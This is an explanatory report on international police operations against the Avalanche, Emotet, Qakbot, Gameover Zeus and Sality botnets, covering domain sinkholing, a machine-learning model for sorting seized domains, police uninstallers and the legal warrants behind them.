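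Technical preparation runs alongside the legal work. In the Avalanche case, a technical group that included Shadowserver built the sinkholes and arranged for registries and registrars to redirect the domain names. Shadowserver was involved for 18 months. The operation against Sality took years to prepare.

Police must keep the planned operation secret from the network's operators. This gets harder as more organizations join, and more than 60 registries took part in the Avalanche takedown. Courts help by sealing documents and forbidding providers to alert their customers. Abuse notices can also tip off the operators, as they did with Dridex, so police have good reason to delay the notices until the operation begins.

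The order of events on the day matters too. If the domain names stop working before police reach the suspects' homes, the suspects have time to wipe their laptops. If police make the arrests first, an accomplice may still be able to move the botnet. Investigators therefore try to do everything at nearly the same time, which is why they want a command post with a direct line to every country. The Avalanche operation began on November 30, 2016, with arrests and searches in five countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Dismantling of International Cyber Criminal Infrastructure Known as Avalanche* (2016). Its organizers announced it the next afternoon. A "day of action" can last several days, and some work continues long afterward. After the Emotet takedown, the authorities sent information about victims worldwide to national computer emergency response teams,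 which then had to get people to clean their machines.

### The private organizations police depend on

Police can't take down a network like Avalanche alone, because they don't run the domain name system or the networks that victims use. CircleID's *‘Avalanche’ Network Dismantled in an International Cyber Operation* lists several outside organizations that helped, including Shadowserver, the Registrar of Last Resort, the domain registries and ICANN.

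The registries have the most direct power. Some will block or redirect a domain name only under an order from a court in their own country, while others may act on a well-documented request. Police need all the registries to cooperate when malware uses a domain generation algorithm.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system worldwide, has contracts with the registries for endings such as .com and .info. These contracts set fees and rules for creating names, so a registry that wants to reserve thousands of names for police may need ICANN to waive some of those fees or rules. ICANN has much less authority over national endings such as .de, so police have to approach those registries one by one.

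Someone then has to manage the domain names, and a commercial registrar has little reason to hold thousands of malicious ones for years without a paying customer. Shadowserver set up a separate nonprofit, the Registrar of Last Resort, to help registries and police with this problem, and the Avalanche takedown was its first full-scale use. Shadowserver also provides free daily lists of infected addresses, but it has no legal power to make network owners act on them.

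Security companies help before and after a takedown. Their analysts take malware apart to find out how it contacts its servers, and their antivirus products show them where it is spreading. For Avalanche, they also worked with police on tools to clean infected computers, and Shadowserver published links to tools from Microsoft, Kaspersky, ESET and others on the day of the announcement. However, a company that publishes its research too early can warn the malware's operators.

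### When the operators are out of reach

The Russian authorities can ignore a request for assistance against a gang that lives in Russia and keeps its main command server there. Police elsewhere still have options, because botnets seldom have all their parts in one country. They can seize relay servers in countries that cooperate, take over .com names through the American registry, or ask a court to make internet providers block certain addresses, as in the ZeroAccess case. If the botnet has several tiers, police can cut off the infected computers without touching the main server.

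However, the gang still has its malware, customers and main server. It may return as soon as it rents new relays if police only removed some of them, but it has to infect new machines if police also took control of the infected computers' connections.

The UN convention might open a formal channel to Moscow, but probably not a reliable one. Russia intends to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, and the Russian constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Prosecutors can still charge the operators and wait for them to travel abroad. In April 2017, Spanish police arrested Pyotr Levashov, the Russian who ran the Kelihos botnet, at the request of the United States while he was on vacation in Barcelona. American authorities began blocking the botnet's domain names within days.

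## How was Avalanche cut off from its domain names in 2016?

Avalanche was a hosting service for other criminals. Its administrators ran relay servers and registered domain names, while customers supplied their own malware, from password stealers to ransomware. More than 20 families of malware used the network. Le Pochat and colleagues call it bulletproof hosting, the usual term for a host that ignores complaints that would make an ordinary company drop a customer.

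Police could seize Avalanche's servers, but its administrators were used to replacing them. Infected computers found the network by domain name, so police also had to take over those names, including hundreds of thousands that nobody had registered yet.

### What the administrators sold

The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, first noticed Avalanche in December 2008 and named it after the flood of phishing emails it sent to trick people into giving up their passwords. In the second half of 2009, Avalanche accounted for about two thirds of all phishing attacks. As banks made stolen passwords harder to use, the gang behind the network began to spread Zeus, a program that gave them control of victims' computers. They then opened the network to other criminals, and by 2015 its administrators were advertising on underground forums.

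Much of what is known about how Avalanche's business worked internally comes from *Behind the Botnet* (Miedema, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The thesis studied about 13 terabytes of data that German police had collected from 19 of Avalanche's machines. The data consisted of disk copies, wiretapped traffic and the administrators' databases. Avalanche had 59 customers, who stayed for 168 days on average and paid $25 to $35 for a domain name and $100 to $150 for a server.

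Miedema estimates the income at $7,500 a month by dividing nearly $60,000 in customer spending by eight months. But the payment records cover about ten months, from June 2015 to early April 2016, so $6,000 may be closer. Either figure is tiny next to the losses from malware on the network, which INTERPOL reported as hundreds of millions of euros. The administrators may have earned more elsewhere, since the FBI linked them to money-laundering schemes that the payment records don't cover.

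### Why it lasted eight years

Avalanche had three layers of servers. The outer layer consisted of machines the gang had hacked by exploiting weak passwords. If an owner cleaned one, the administrators could replace it with another. The middle layer consisted of 16 relay servers rented from 15 hosting companies, and the inner layer contained the central command server and the customers' systems.

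Each domain name also led to several hacked machines at once, which the administrators regularly swapped for others. They did the same with the name servers, the machines that tell a computer which IP address belongs to a domain name. A victim's computer that looked up the same name twice could therefore get different answers from different machines. This technique, called double fast flux, made blocking individual IP addresses nearly useless.

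The administrators monitored their network from a central server, which regularly requested a test page through the relays and recorded which ones failed to pass it on. They also copied the public blocklists of Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spam and malware, to see which of their domain names were listed. Of 916 names in one database, 144 had a blocklist entry. A backup seems to have run every two hours. The gang bought domain names under invented or stolen identities through nine registrars, including some in Hong Kong and the Bahamas.

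Miedema concludes that almost everything in the business was easy to replace except the administrators and their software. That fits the evidence, though a study of one botnet can't show which precaution mattered most. Some of the precautions also created risks for the operators. The test requests passed through every layer, so anyone who wiretapped one server could work out the addresses and roles of others. Of 3,304 IP addresses that appeared in remote-login traffic, 339 seemed to be ordinary home or mobile connections in the EU, where a court could have ordered the internet provider to identify the customer.

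### Four years of investigation

German police began investigating in 2012, after people reported ransomware on their computers. Investigators traced the emails that carried it to a set of servers, but the servers changed every week or two. Many were abroad, so police needed help from foreign authorities to monitor them, and the German prosecutor, Frank Lange, complained that Americans did not take mail from a German judge seriously. The disks police did obtain were often encrypted.

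In 2014 the investigators found a database of 18 million stolen email addresses and passwords, and realized that not all the victims were German and that the network was serving other criminals. From June 2015 they worked with the FBI, which had opened its own case because of American victims. Together they identified 16 suspects and the two administrators. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the Fraunhofer research institute analyzed more than 130 terabytes of captured data to map the servers, according to iTnews' *EU, US cops kill Avalanche global crime botnet*.

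On November 30, 2016, police searched 37 premises and arrested five people, including both administrators. They seized 39 servers, and another 221 went offline as a result of abuse notices. Registries and registrars blocked or redirected more than 800,000 domain names across more than 60 top-level domains.

Some sources count 30 countries in the operation and others count more than 40. The domain names alone involved 57 jurisdictions, according to Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018).

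### Working out next year's names

Analysts took apart the malware used by Avalanche's customers and recovered its domain generation algorithms. The Fraunhofer institute then ran these algorithms with future dates to list the domain names that infected computers would try over the following year.

Police could block the domain names a year ahead because the malware's rules for generating them used only inputs known in advance. Some malware uses unpredictable inputs. The Bedep family, for example, calculated its names from currency exchange rates, so neither police nor criminals could have listed the next year's names. Le Pochat and colleagues found no such rule among the malware that Avalanche's customers used.

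A domain name matters only while the malware will try to contact it. For Nymaim, a family of ransomware, that could be a single day, while names from the banking malware Tiny Banker never expired. Some names were also more plausible than others as the address of a legitimate business. CoreBot's rule produced 0a85rcbe2wb5n5fkni4i4y.com for January 21, 2018, which a business would be unlikely to want. But Matsnu combined words from a list to produce researchmadness.com, and Nymaim's short random names included arbres.com ("arbres" is French for "trees").

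One name on the list, sixt.com, was written into Nymaim's code rather than generated by an algorithm. It was the real website of the car rental company Sixt. On an infected computer, the malware changed the lookup result so that the name led to a criminal server, which helped the traffic get past filters that trusted the name. If police had seized every name they found in the malware, they would have taken Sixt's website offline.

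### Block, seize or leave alone

The investigators chose one of three actions for each name on the list. If nobody had registered a name, the registry blocked its registration. Nearly all the names were unregistered, and blocking them was unlikely to hurt anyone, except perhaps someone who later wanted one.

Police seized domain names that criminals seemed to have registered and redirected them to Shadowserver's sinkholes. Each seizure needed a legal procedure such as a court order. Police left alone names whose owners seemed innocent and names that other security organizations had already sinkholed.

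The hard part was telling criminal owners from innocent ones. In the 2018 round, the list contained about 854,000 names, of which only 2,010 had owners. Security organizations had already sinkholed 594 of those. Investigators judged 1,014 of the remaining 1,416 to be benign and 402 malicious. If they had seized all 1,416, about 72% of the seizures would have taken names from innocent owners.

| Round | Benign | Malicious | Total sorted | Share benign |
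|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,397 | 1,145 | 2,542 | 55% |
| 2018 | 1,014 | 402 | 1,416 | 72% |
| 2019, for names up to 2024 | 4,945 | 1,053 | 5,998 | 82% |

The share in the last row, from Le Pochat and colleagues, is high partly because they looked further ahead. Criminals tend to register a name shortly before their malware will try it, so they had little reason in 2019 to own names for 2023. An ordinary business that happened to have such a name might have owned it for years. The researchers also classified the names in the last row themselves, while prosecutors and police classified those in the other two.

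### Sorting the names with a model

In the early rounds, investigators sorted the names by hand. Le Pochat and colleagues had access to the investigators' decisions from 2017 and 2018, and built a machine-learning model to automate part of the sorting.

The usual signs of a malicious domain were little help. Nearly every name on the list came from an algorithm, so looking random didn't set the malicious ones apart. Bulk registration, which is common among spammers, wasn't a reliable sign either, because a botnet operator needs only one working name at a time. Checking domains for malware would miss those that criminals had bought and left idle until they were needed. The researchers also couldn't visit the websites, because a visit might have warned the criminals.

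They instead calculated 36 features for each name from records that others had already collected. The features included how long ago the owner had registered the name, whether the Internet Archive had saved pages from it and how often computers had looked it up. They expected honest owners to invest in their names, and criminals to want cheap names they could use soon. The most informative feature was the time between a name's registration and its expiry date, followed closely by its age on the day of the takedown.

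The model combined many small decision trees to score how malicious each name seemed. When the researchers trained and tested it on decisions from 2017, it got 93.4% right. When they trained it on the 2017 decisions and tested it on those from 2018, it got 84.3% right, so the differences between honest and criminal owners had evidently shifted in a year. Adding a random 15% of the 2018 names to the training data, with the investigators' decisions, raised accuracy only to 86.4%.

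Most of the improvement came from leaving the difficult names to people. The researchers set two limits on the model's score, aiming for an error rate of 2%. The model classified the names above the upper limit and below the lower one, and investigators would check the rest. This brought accuracy to 97.6%, with 66.2% less manual work than sorting every name by hand. Police used the model in the 2019 round, where it saved 76.9% of the manual work.

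The 97.6% is therefore a score for people and software together, not for the model alone. It also treats the investigators' decisions as correct, so it can't reveal any mistakes they made. There is no accuracy figure for 2019 because the model had helped make the decisions that the researchers would have tested it against.

The combined method wrongly marked 2.3% of benign names as malicious, which would be about 23 of the 1,014 in 2018, so even a small error rate affects real owners. It missed 2.6% of the malicious names, or about 10 of 402. Even one missed name could do serious damage, because an operator may need only one to reach the computers infected with a given malware. If police tolerated an error rate of only 0.5%, the model could decide just 35.7% of the names by itself.

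The benign domain names the model misclassified were mostly new, so a business that has just opened its website is at more risk than one that has had the same name since 1999.

The model also did much worse without registration records. Registries began hiding owners' personal details in 2018 because of European privacy law, and the researchers' data predates that change. But the two best features are dates rather than personal details, so the change may hurt the model less than that drop in performance suggests.

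An owner who loses a domain name by mistake may have trouble getting it back. In December 2019, shortly after the fourth round, Susam Pal wrote that his domain had a new registrar, listed the Verden Public Prosecutor's Office as its registrant, and pointed to Shadowserver's sinkholes. He worked out what had happened by searching for the name of the German office. Le Pochat and colleagues cite his case as a sign that challenging a seizure can be difficult and opaque. It isn't clear whether the model or a person had decided to seize his domain.

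### Why police had to do it again every year

The first round of blocks covered only the names for the following year. If the blocks had lapsed while computers were still infected, criminals could have registered new names and regained control of those computers. The organizers therefore had to calculate a new list and go back to the registries each November, unless owners cleaned their machines first.

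In 2016, police cut Avalanche off from its domain names by using court orders where they could get them and asking registries to cooperate voluntarily where they couldn't. One order was a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Pennsylvania, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That year's list of targeted domains had about 832,000 names.

The second round, in November 2017, added a botnet called Andromeda, which criminals had used to spread about 80 other families of malware. Police had left it out of the first round to protect an investigation the FBI was running with Microsoft. Police in Belarus arrested a suspect, and authorities seized or shut down seven command servers in six countries. Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017) reports that about two million IP addresses contacted the Andromeda sinkholes within 48 hours.

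The organizers hoped that a third round would be unnecessary, but they had missed one Russian domain name. It was off the market after an earlier action, and nobody had sinkholed it. It came back on sale in 2018, and Shadowserver bought it that August. More than two million additional IP addresses then began connecting to the sinkhole. If a criminal had bought the name first, they might have gained control of the computers at those addresses. Shadowserver temporarily lost the name that autumn because of a mistaken abuse report in Russia.

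The discovery helped persuade police to repeat the operation in November 2018, when the list grew to 854,000 names under 78 endings. Germany could not provide court orders this time, so the organizers had only American orders and supporting letters from the German prosecutor. Many registries outside the United States must therefore have chosen to help. They had already helped twice, and the organizers relied on those relationships.

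In 2019 police dealt with almost two million names that the malware would try over the next five years, instead of just the next year, bringing the total over the four rounds to more than 4.3 million. A longer list avoids yearly negotiations, but the decisions on it become outdated. An honest owner whom police left alone in 2019 might let the name expire in 2021, and a criminal could then buy it before the malware tries it.

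Infections continued long after the first three rounds. The sinkholes recorded about 100,000 IP addresses a day in the first year, 1.3 million in the second and 1.6 million at the start of the third. Most of that rise came from adding Andromeda and the missing Russian domain name, so it doesn't mean the malware was spreading. Shadowserver still called the pace of cleanup disappointing. In January 2020, more than two million addresses were contacting the network.

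The five-year list ran out in 2024, and it's unclear whether police have renewed it. At least some of the sinkholes seem to have stayed in use, because NCSC Ireland still listed Andromeda among the infections in its sinkhole reports in 2025 or later.

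## How were Emotet and Qakbot turned against their operators?

Police used the automatic update function that the Emotet and Qakbot gangs had built for themselves. Seizing domain names, as police did with Avalanche, would not have stopped either botnet, because both found their servers through lists of IP addresses.

A botnet operator has to keep updating the malware on infected computers because antivirus programs learn to recognize each version. In the summer of 2019, about 200 new versions of Emotet appeared every day, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. Infected computers downloaded and ran these files without their owners' approval. They would also run a file from the police if it came from the right server and the police had the right encryption keys. Anyone who controls both the server and the keys can therefore send a file that stops the computers from accepting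 anything more from the operator.

The FBI had turned the Coreflood botnet against its operators in 2011, but that was simpler because Coreflood didn't check who was sending its commands. Emotet and Qakbot encrypted their traffic, so police first had to get into the gangs' machines.

### How Dutch police got into Emotet's servers

Dutch police opened their investigation in July 2019 after a warning from American authorities. Marijn Schuurbiers, head of the Dutch police's high-tech crime team, and a colleague who used a false name later described the next eighteen months to Computable.

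The police wiretapped command servers and followed the traffic from one server to the next. They also worked with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who tracked Emotet and published their findings. After its members signed nondisclosure agreements, the police could tell them what they had learned from the wiretaps, and the specialists explained how the malware worked.

By April 2020 investigators had a detailed map of the network. Emotet ran on hundreds of servers and consisted of three botnets, known as epochs. Each epoch had its own victims, servers and encryption keys, and computers in one could not communicate with the other two. Police therefore needed the keys to all three epochs to reach every victim.

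The investigators could also see when victims' computers were communicating with the command servers. Ransomware usually followed some time after the first infection, so they often had time to warn a company. But a warning might alert the gang, and the investigators would learn more about its methods if they kept watching. They decided to warn companies as quickly as they could, through covert channels that protected the investigation.

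At this point the police could only watch, because Emotet's three main command servers were in Russia. The Dutch power to hack applies only on Dutch territory, and requests to Russia for legal assistance produce no results, according to Computable. In late September 2020, the gang moved two of the servers to a hosting company in the Netherlands. Schuurbiers thought the servers were handling too much traffic to run well in Russia.

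Police began tapping the two servers in October and broke into them in December, with the prosecutors' permission. They went in at night, when the gang was less active. Once inside, police could see how the operators started new campaigns and stole passwords from infected computers, and which other servers the operators used.

Schuurbiers gave most of the credit to cooperation with other countries and private specialists, which explains why the police understood Emotet well enough to exploit the gang's mistake. But the police gained legal access to the servers only because the gang moved them, and they can't count on their next target doing the same.

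Dutch and German police built replacement servers. In the last week of January 2021, the Dutch team locked the operators out and put its own update on the central servers for infected computers to download. German authorities seized 17 servers. A Swiss specialist told Krebs on Security (2021) that 98 Emotet control servers had been active before January 25. On January 27, his site listed 20, and police may already have controlled some of those.

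Emotet's hacked web servers were a separate problem because their owners were victims too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies about compromised IP addresses on their networks and told authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of others.

### The file that replaced Emotet

In an affidavit dated February 22, 2021, which the U.S. Department of Justice submitted to a federal court in North Carolina, an FBI agent explained how the police file worked. Emotet had two further tiers of servers behind its hacked web servers. A foreign police force had gained access to some of those servers in its own country, and on one of them it replaced an Emotet file with its own.

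Infected computers made contact about every fifteen minutes and downloaded the police file during a routine Emotet update. The file replaced the malware's encryption keys and server list with ones the police controlled. When a computer next made contact, a police server recorded its IP address so that someone could warn the owner, but did not copy the contents of its messages.

Changing both the keys and the list gave the police more protection than either change alone. If the police had changed only the keys, the computers would have kept contacting the operators' servers, making the victims harder to find. The operators could have regained control by obtaining one of the addresses on the new list if the keys had stayed the same.

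Investigators redirected Emotet's victims to police servers, which Eurojust called "a unique and new approach", although the FBI had run substitute servers for Coreflood ten years earlier. The bigger change was that computers infected with Emotet received a lasting new configuration, while those infected with Coreflood needed a new stop command after every restart.

The FBI agent did not name the foreign police force. Dutch police announced that they had placed the update on "the Dutch central servers", which fits the agent's description. But Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analyzed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, mention a news report that the force was Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA. The two accounts may not conflict, because the Dutch controlled the servers and the BKA led the later removal of the malware.

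### Why the FBI asked for a warrant

No FBI agent had placed the file, and the server was overseas. An FBI agent still asked for a warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that American and foreign officers were working as a "joint venture".

The term "joint venture" comes from American case law on searches by foreign police. The Fourth Amendment restrains American officials, so courts generally don't apply it when foreign police act on their own, even if they share the results with the FBI. But if American agents play a large enough part, a court can treat the search as a joint venture and hold it to American standards. In the Emotet case, the FBI was collaborating with the foreign force, and the file was reaching computers in the United States. Without a warrant, the FBI risked a later ruling that it had taken part in an unlawful search.

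The warrant removed most of that risk with little downside. It also let the government avoid saying whether it needed a warrant, so the Emotet case did not settle that question.

The FBI had already obtained three warrants for the operation, the last of which expired on February 19. The new request covered 14 days and relied on the rule that lets one judge authorize remote searches in many districts. It described the keys and server lists as information to be seized or copied. It did not allow agents to collect the content of communications or change the computers in ways the affidavit did not describe.

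### Did the file reach only 2,000 of 45,000 computers?

By February 19, the file had reached about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 American computers listed as infected.

The true share was probably higher, because the two numbers measure different things. The 45,000 came from IP addresses that had contacted Emotet's servers at some point between April 2020 and January 2021. The agent described those computers as still infected, but the logged addresses can't prove that, since someone who cleaned a laptop in June would still have left one or more addresses in the log. The 2,000 were computers that still had Emotet, were switched on and reached the right server during a 25-day period.

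The figure of 45,000 was also approximate. The U.S. Department of Justice's January announcement gave it for a period ending January 17, and the February affidavit repeated it for a period ending January 22.

A German figure shows a similar gap. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes a BKA statement that police had redirected the malware on more than 50,000 systems to their own servers by April 16. If the BKA was counting systems worldwide, that was about 3% of the 1.6 million that investigators had listed. The other 97% are unlikely to have all stayed infected but offline for nearly three months. Many had probably lost Emotet before the operation began, or were the same computers counted again under new addresses.

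However, the FBI asked for two more weeks because it knew of thousands of infected computers in the United States that had not yet received the file.

### The removal on April 25, 2021

Changing the keys and servers left the malware on victims' computers, but the police file also contained a routine to remove it on a set date. A researcher noticed the routine soon after the takedown.

Hasherezade and Segura found that when the file started, it compared the computer's clock with that date. If the date had not arrived, the file loaded what looked like an ordinary copy of Emotet, except that it contacted police servers. The file kept checking the clock, and once the date had passed, it deleted the Windows settings that made Emotet start with the computer, tried to move itself to a folder for temporary files, and shut down.

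The first report of the routine gave the date as March 25, but the code counted months from zero, so month 3 was April. The police programmers also made a small mistake, using a 0 instead of a 1 in the instruction for generating a temporary file name. Windows therefore created a file with that name, and the police file could not be moved there. The police file stayed on the disk, but this did no harm because nothing would start it again.

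The removal took place on Sunday, April 25, at 1 p.m. by each computer's clock. Europol told SearchSecurity that the BKA led the action and that Europol was not involved.

The BKA explained the three-month wait by pointing to a January statement that police had made the malware harmless but still needed to identify the affected systems, so that they could gather evidence and owners could clean their computers fully. Hasherezade and Segura suggested that system administrators needed time to look for other infections. Both explanations make sense for a loader, because deleting Emotet at once would have ended its contacts with the police servers, and police might never have identified some computers on which other malware was still running.

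The February US affidavit described the new keys and server list but did not mention the deletion, although the file already contained the code to do it. The affidavit requested 14 days, which ended in early March, about seven weeks before the deletion.

### How the FBI prepared to take over Qakbot

The FBI gained access to computers used by Qakbot's administrators. According to the Justice Department, it also got into a command server. An FBI official told reporters that the bureau had also accessed the online panel criminals used to control the botnet (Krebs on Security, 2023). The published court papers are partly redacted and don't reveal how the FBI first got in.

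Agents had been gathering evidence against people connected with Qakbot since at least May 2022. That month someone called "admin" hired an FBI informant to find contact details for a Chicago law firm that had been infected with Qakbot and then attacked with ransomware. The informant supplied the phone number of an undercover agent, who posed as the firm's owner and recorded the callers demanding a ransom. "Admin" paid the informant about $150 in Bitcoin. Agents traced the payment to a group of addresses they had linked to Qakbot, according to the FBI's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023).

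The administrators' computers led the FBI to servers around the world, including eight at American hosting companies. One of the eight ran twelve virtual machines, each with a different antivirus program. The FBI believed the gang used them to test whether new versions of Qakbot would escape detection. Another server held 333 gigabytes of data that seemed to come from a victim company's email system.

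The FBI also had the encryption keys it needed to take down Qakbot. Secureworks' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* (2023) says that the replacement servers also needed a certificate for signing messages. A digital signature lets the receiving computer check that a message came from someone who holds a particular secret key. Without that key, a police server could have received traffic from infected computers but not given them orders. The FBI evidently had what it needed to sign orders, though it's not clear where that came from.

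### The four steps of the Qakbot operation

Qakbot was difficult to seize in the ordinary way. Its first tier consisted of victims' computers running the gang's relay program, called a "supernode" module, and the servers in the other two tiers were all outside the United States. The FBI decided to take control of the first tier remotely and use it to reach the other infected computers.

On August 21, 2023, a federal magistrate judge in Los Angeles signed the warrant. In its application, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) described four steps:

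1. The FBI would identify the computers that were currently working as first-tier relays.
2. An FBI computer would contact each relay, using Qakbot's own commands and encryption keys, and instruct it to install an FBI version of the supernode module. This version had a new key, so Qakbot's administrators could no longer communicate with the relay.
3. The FBI would instruct the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of the second tier.
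4. When an infected computer next made contact, the FBI server would instruct it to download the uninstaller.

The FBI had to replace the old key before redirecting the relays, because otherwise the administrators could have tried to redirect them back. Once the relays were redirected, any infected computer that was switched on would soon connect, because Qakbot tried to make contact every one to four minutes. Each infected computer had a list of 10 to 20 relays to try.

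The FBI server would log only IP addresses and routing information, so that the FBI could notify victims, and prosecutors planned to get a pen-trap order for this logging. The server would not pass messages on or record their content.

The FBI asked for 14 days to distribute the two files. It also asked to delay notifying owners until 30 days after it had finished collecting information. It said the administrators would probably hear of any earlier notice and could then destroy evidence, warn accomplices or flee. The authorities would try to notify owners sooner if that danger passed.

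The operation was secret for only a few days, from its start on August 25 until the government announced it on August 29. But most people whose computers were infected would not have known that the announcement concerned them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware* reports that Shadowserver sent data on past infections to 201 national response teams and to network owners. The FBI also gave stolen login details to Have I Been Pwned, a free website where people can check whether criminals have their passwords.

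### How the uninstaller worked

The FBI told the judge that it had tested both files extensively and reviewed their source code to make sure they would not harm other software. Outside analysts could soon check for themselves, because several companies were monitoring Qakbot when the FBI took it over. Secureworks saw the file going out at 23:27 UTC on August 25. *QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (Eckardt, 2023) found that the FBI's program had been compiled on August 16, five days before the judge signed the warrant.

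The FBI's program was only about 11 kilobytes. It sent Qakbot a command to shut itself down and didn't search the disk for files to delete. The parts of Qakbot running on a computer exchanged messages through a named pipe, a channel that Windows provides for programs to communicate. Qakbot calculated the pipe's name from the computer's name, the disk's serial number and the user's name, so it varied between computers. The FBI's program repeated the calculation to find the pipe, then sent the shutdown command through it.

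This would normally stop malware only until the next restart, as with Coreflood. But to avoid detection, Qakbot deleted its own file and startup entry as soon as it was running, and put them back when it noticed that Windows was shutting down. The shutdown command stopped Qakbot without putting them back, so nothing remained that could start it again. The gang had probably created the command for updates, so that a new copy of Qakbot could replace an old one.

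Eckardt found two cases in which the FBI's program would fail. It would crash on some older Windows computers because they lacked a Microsoft component it needed. It would also fail on computers running versions of Qakbot from before November 2022, when Qakbot's developers added the type of command the FBI used to deliver the program. Those versions returned an error message, and in Eckardt's tests the server kept sending the same command.

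Neither problem seems serious. Most people were using Windows 10 or 11, on which the program should have worked. Any surviving copy of Qakbot either could not find a server or was in contact with one the police controlled. Still, advance testing could not cover every version of Windows and Qakbot on hundreds of thousands of computers the FBI had never examined.

### Computers, servers and cryptocurrency

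The FBI listed about 700,000 computers as infected, including some 200,000 in the United States, but it did not necessarily clean them all. On the day of the announcement, Krebs on Security wrote that the operation had removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of computers. That is far fewer, but the earlier caution about counting IP addresses applies here too.

Police also seized more than 50 servers. According to DutchNews.nl (2023), 22 of the servers were in the Netherlands, and police took eight offline in Germany and six in France. American officials reported recovering more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other login details, while Dutch police reported 7.6 billion email addresses and login codes, so they must have been counting different things.

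The FBI also went after the gang's money. On one administrator's computer, agents found a file called "license.txt" in a folder that normally holds Windows updates. It led them to cryptocurrency wallets, programs or devices that store the keys needed to spend the currency. Another file, "payments.txt", listed ransomware victims and the fees the administrators had received.

On August 23 the FBI applied for a warrant to seize the contents of 20 wallets. Anyone with a wallet's keys, or the recovery phrase its software can use to recreate them, can move the money. The FBI planned to transfer everything to government wallets online, without help from any company, so its agents had presumably found the keys or phrases. The government announced that it had seized about $8.6 million. In May 2025, prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow with leading the group. By then they had seized more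 than $24 million from him in total, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*.

In most of the examples where the FBI could compare the fee with the ransom, the administrators received about 10% for providing access. They sometimes received much more. In the Conti case of 2021, they got nearly half of the ransom, and in September 2022 they got 63.14 of the 143.5 bitcoins, or 44%, from one payment to the Black Basta group.

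### What the police left on the computers

Neither police file removed other criminals' malware, so Shadowserver's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* (2023) urged computer owners to check for further infections. After the Emotet operation, Krebs on Security noted that some owners might have to rebuild their computers completely.

Both warrants deliberately limited removal to Emotet and Qakbot themselves. Police had studied both closely and knew how the police files would affect them, but they did not know as much about every program that paying customers might have installed. Removing all of those programs would have required a separate method for each, with a greater risk of damaging something the computer's owner needed. The operations also could not take back passwords that the gangs had already stolen, and both botnets later returned.

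Before police could send either file, they needed access that a court order alone couldn't provide. For Emotet, they investigated for a year and a half and were inside two of the main servers for weeks. For Qakbot, the FBI had the administrators' computers, the encryption keys, a way to sign messages and a detailed understanding of the commands. A judge can allow police to send a command to infected computers, but the computers will reject it if they require a signature the police can't produce. An operator who kept the signing key on a computer that investigators never found could still block this method, even if they had seized every server.

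## Can a botnet without a central server be taken down?

On August 31, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike, working with American and European authorities, disabled Sality, a botnet with no command server for police to seize. CrowdStrike corrupted the lists of addresses that infected computers used to find one another. Nobody without the operator's signing key could send those computers an uninstaller, because they checked each new program for the operator's digital signature.

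### How orders pass from neighbor to neighbor

Each computer in a peer-to-peer botnet keeps a list of other infected computers, its peers. It contacts them regularly to exchange orders, updates and the addresses of more peers. The operator can give an order to a few machines, and the network spreads it to the rest.

Routers and firewalls block most incoming connections, so Sality's network relied on the infected machines that anyone on the internet could reach. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) calls these machines super peers.

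Seizing one super peer achieves little. Suppose an infected computer has the addresses of fifty super peers and police seize ten. The computer drops the ten that no longer respond and gets its next orders from the other forty, while police have taken ten machines away from victims. Europol said of the Sality botnet that removing individual parts doesn't necessarily bring down the wider network (*Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet*, The Sofia Globe, 2026).

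Infected computers in a botnet without a central server have to use addresses they get from unknown machines. If defenders can get enough false addresses onto enough of the computers' lists, they can cut off the operator without seizing any victim's machine.

### Gameover Zeus, 2014

Criminals used Gameover Zeus to steal banking passwords, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. Researchers thought it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014).

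Its developers had prepared for an attack on the peer lists. According to the Shadowserver Foundation (2014), the malware protected its most important commands with digital signatures, resisted false addresses and could automatically blacklist suspicious machines. If a computer lost contact with its peers, it fell back on a domain generation algorithm that produced 1,000 domain names a week.

Corrupting the lists alone would therefore have sent the computers to the fallback names, where the gang could have been waiting, and blocking the names alone would have left the peer-to-peer network running. CrowdStrike's *Gameover* (2014) explains that the defenders did both. They worked out the names in advance and redirected them to sinkholes, and they spread their own peer list through the botnet, which kept the gang from introducing new peers. At the same time, they took the gang's servers offline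 so that it couldn't repair the damage in the first few hours.

The legal preparation took about three weeks, according to *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks for the Gameover Zeus* (2014), by the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division. On May 7, Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kiev and Donetsk. On May 28, prosecutors obtained civil orders under the fraud and interception laws they had used against Coreflood. The orders let them redirect infected computers to a substitute server and record the victims' addresses. Two days later, police began seizing servers in seven countries. Over the weekend, the gang tried to regain control while the FBI and its partners worked around the clock from command posts in the United States and The Hague.

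By July, all or nearly all of the active infected computers were contacting only the substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014). The number of infected computers had fallen by 31%. The initial number is less certain. Caldwell said the operation had freed more than 300,000 computers over the first weekend. CrowdStrike later put the total at more than two million, twice the highest earlier estimate, and called that a lower bound.

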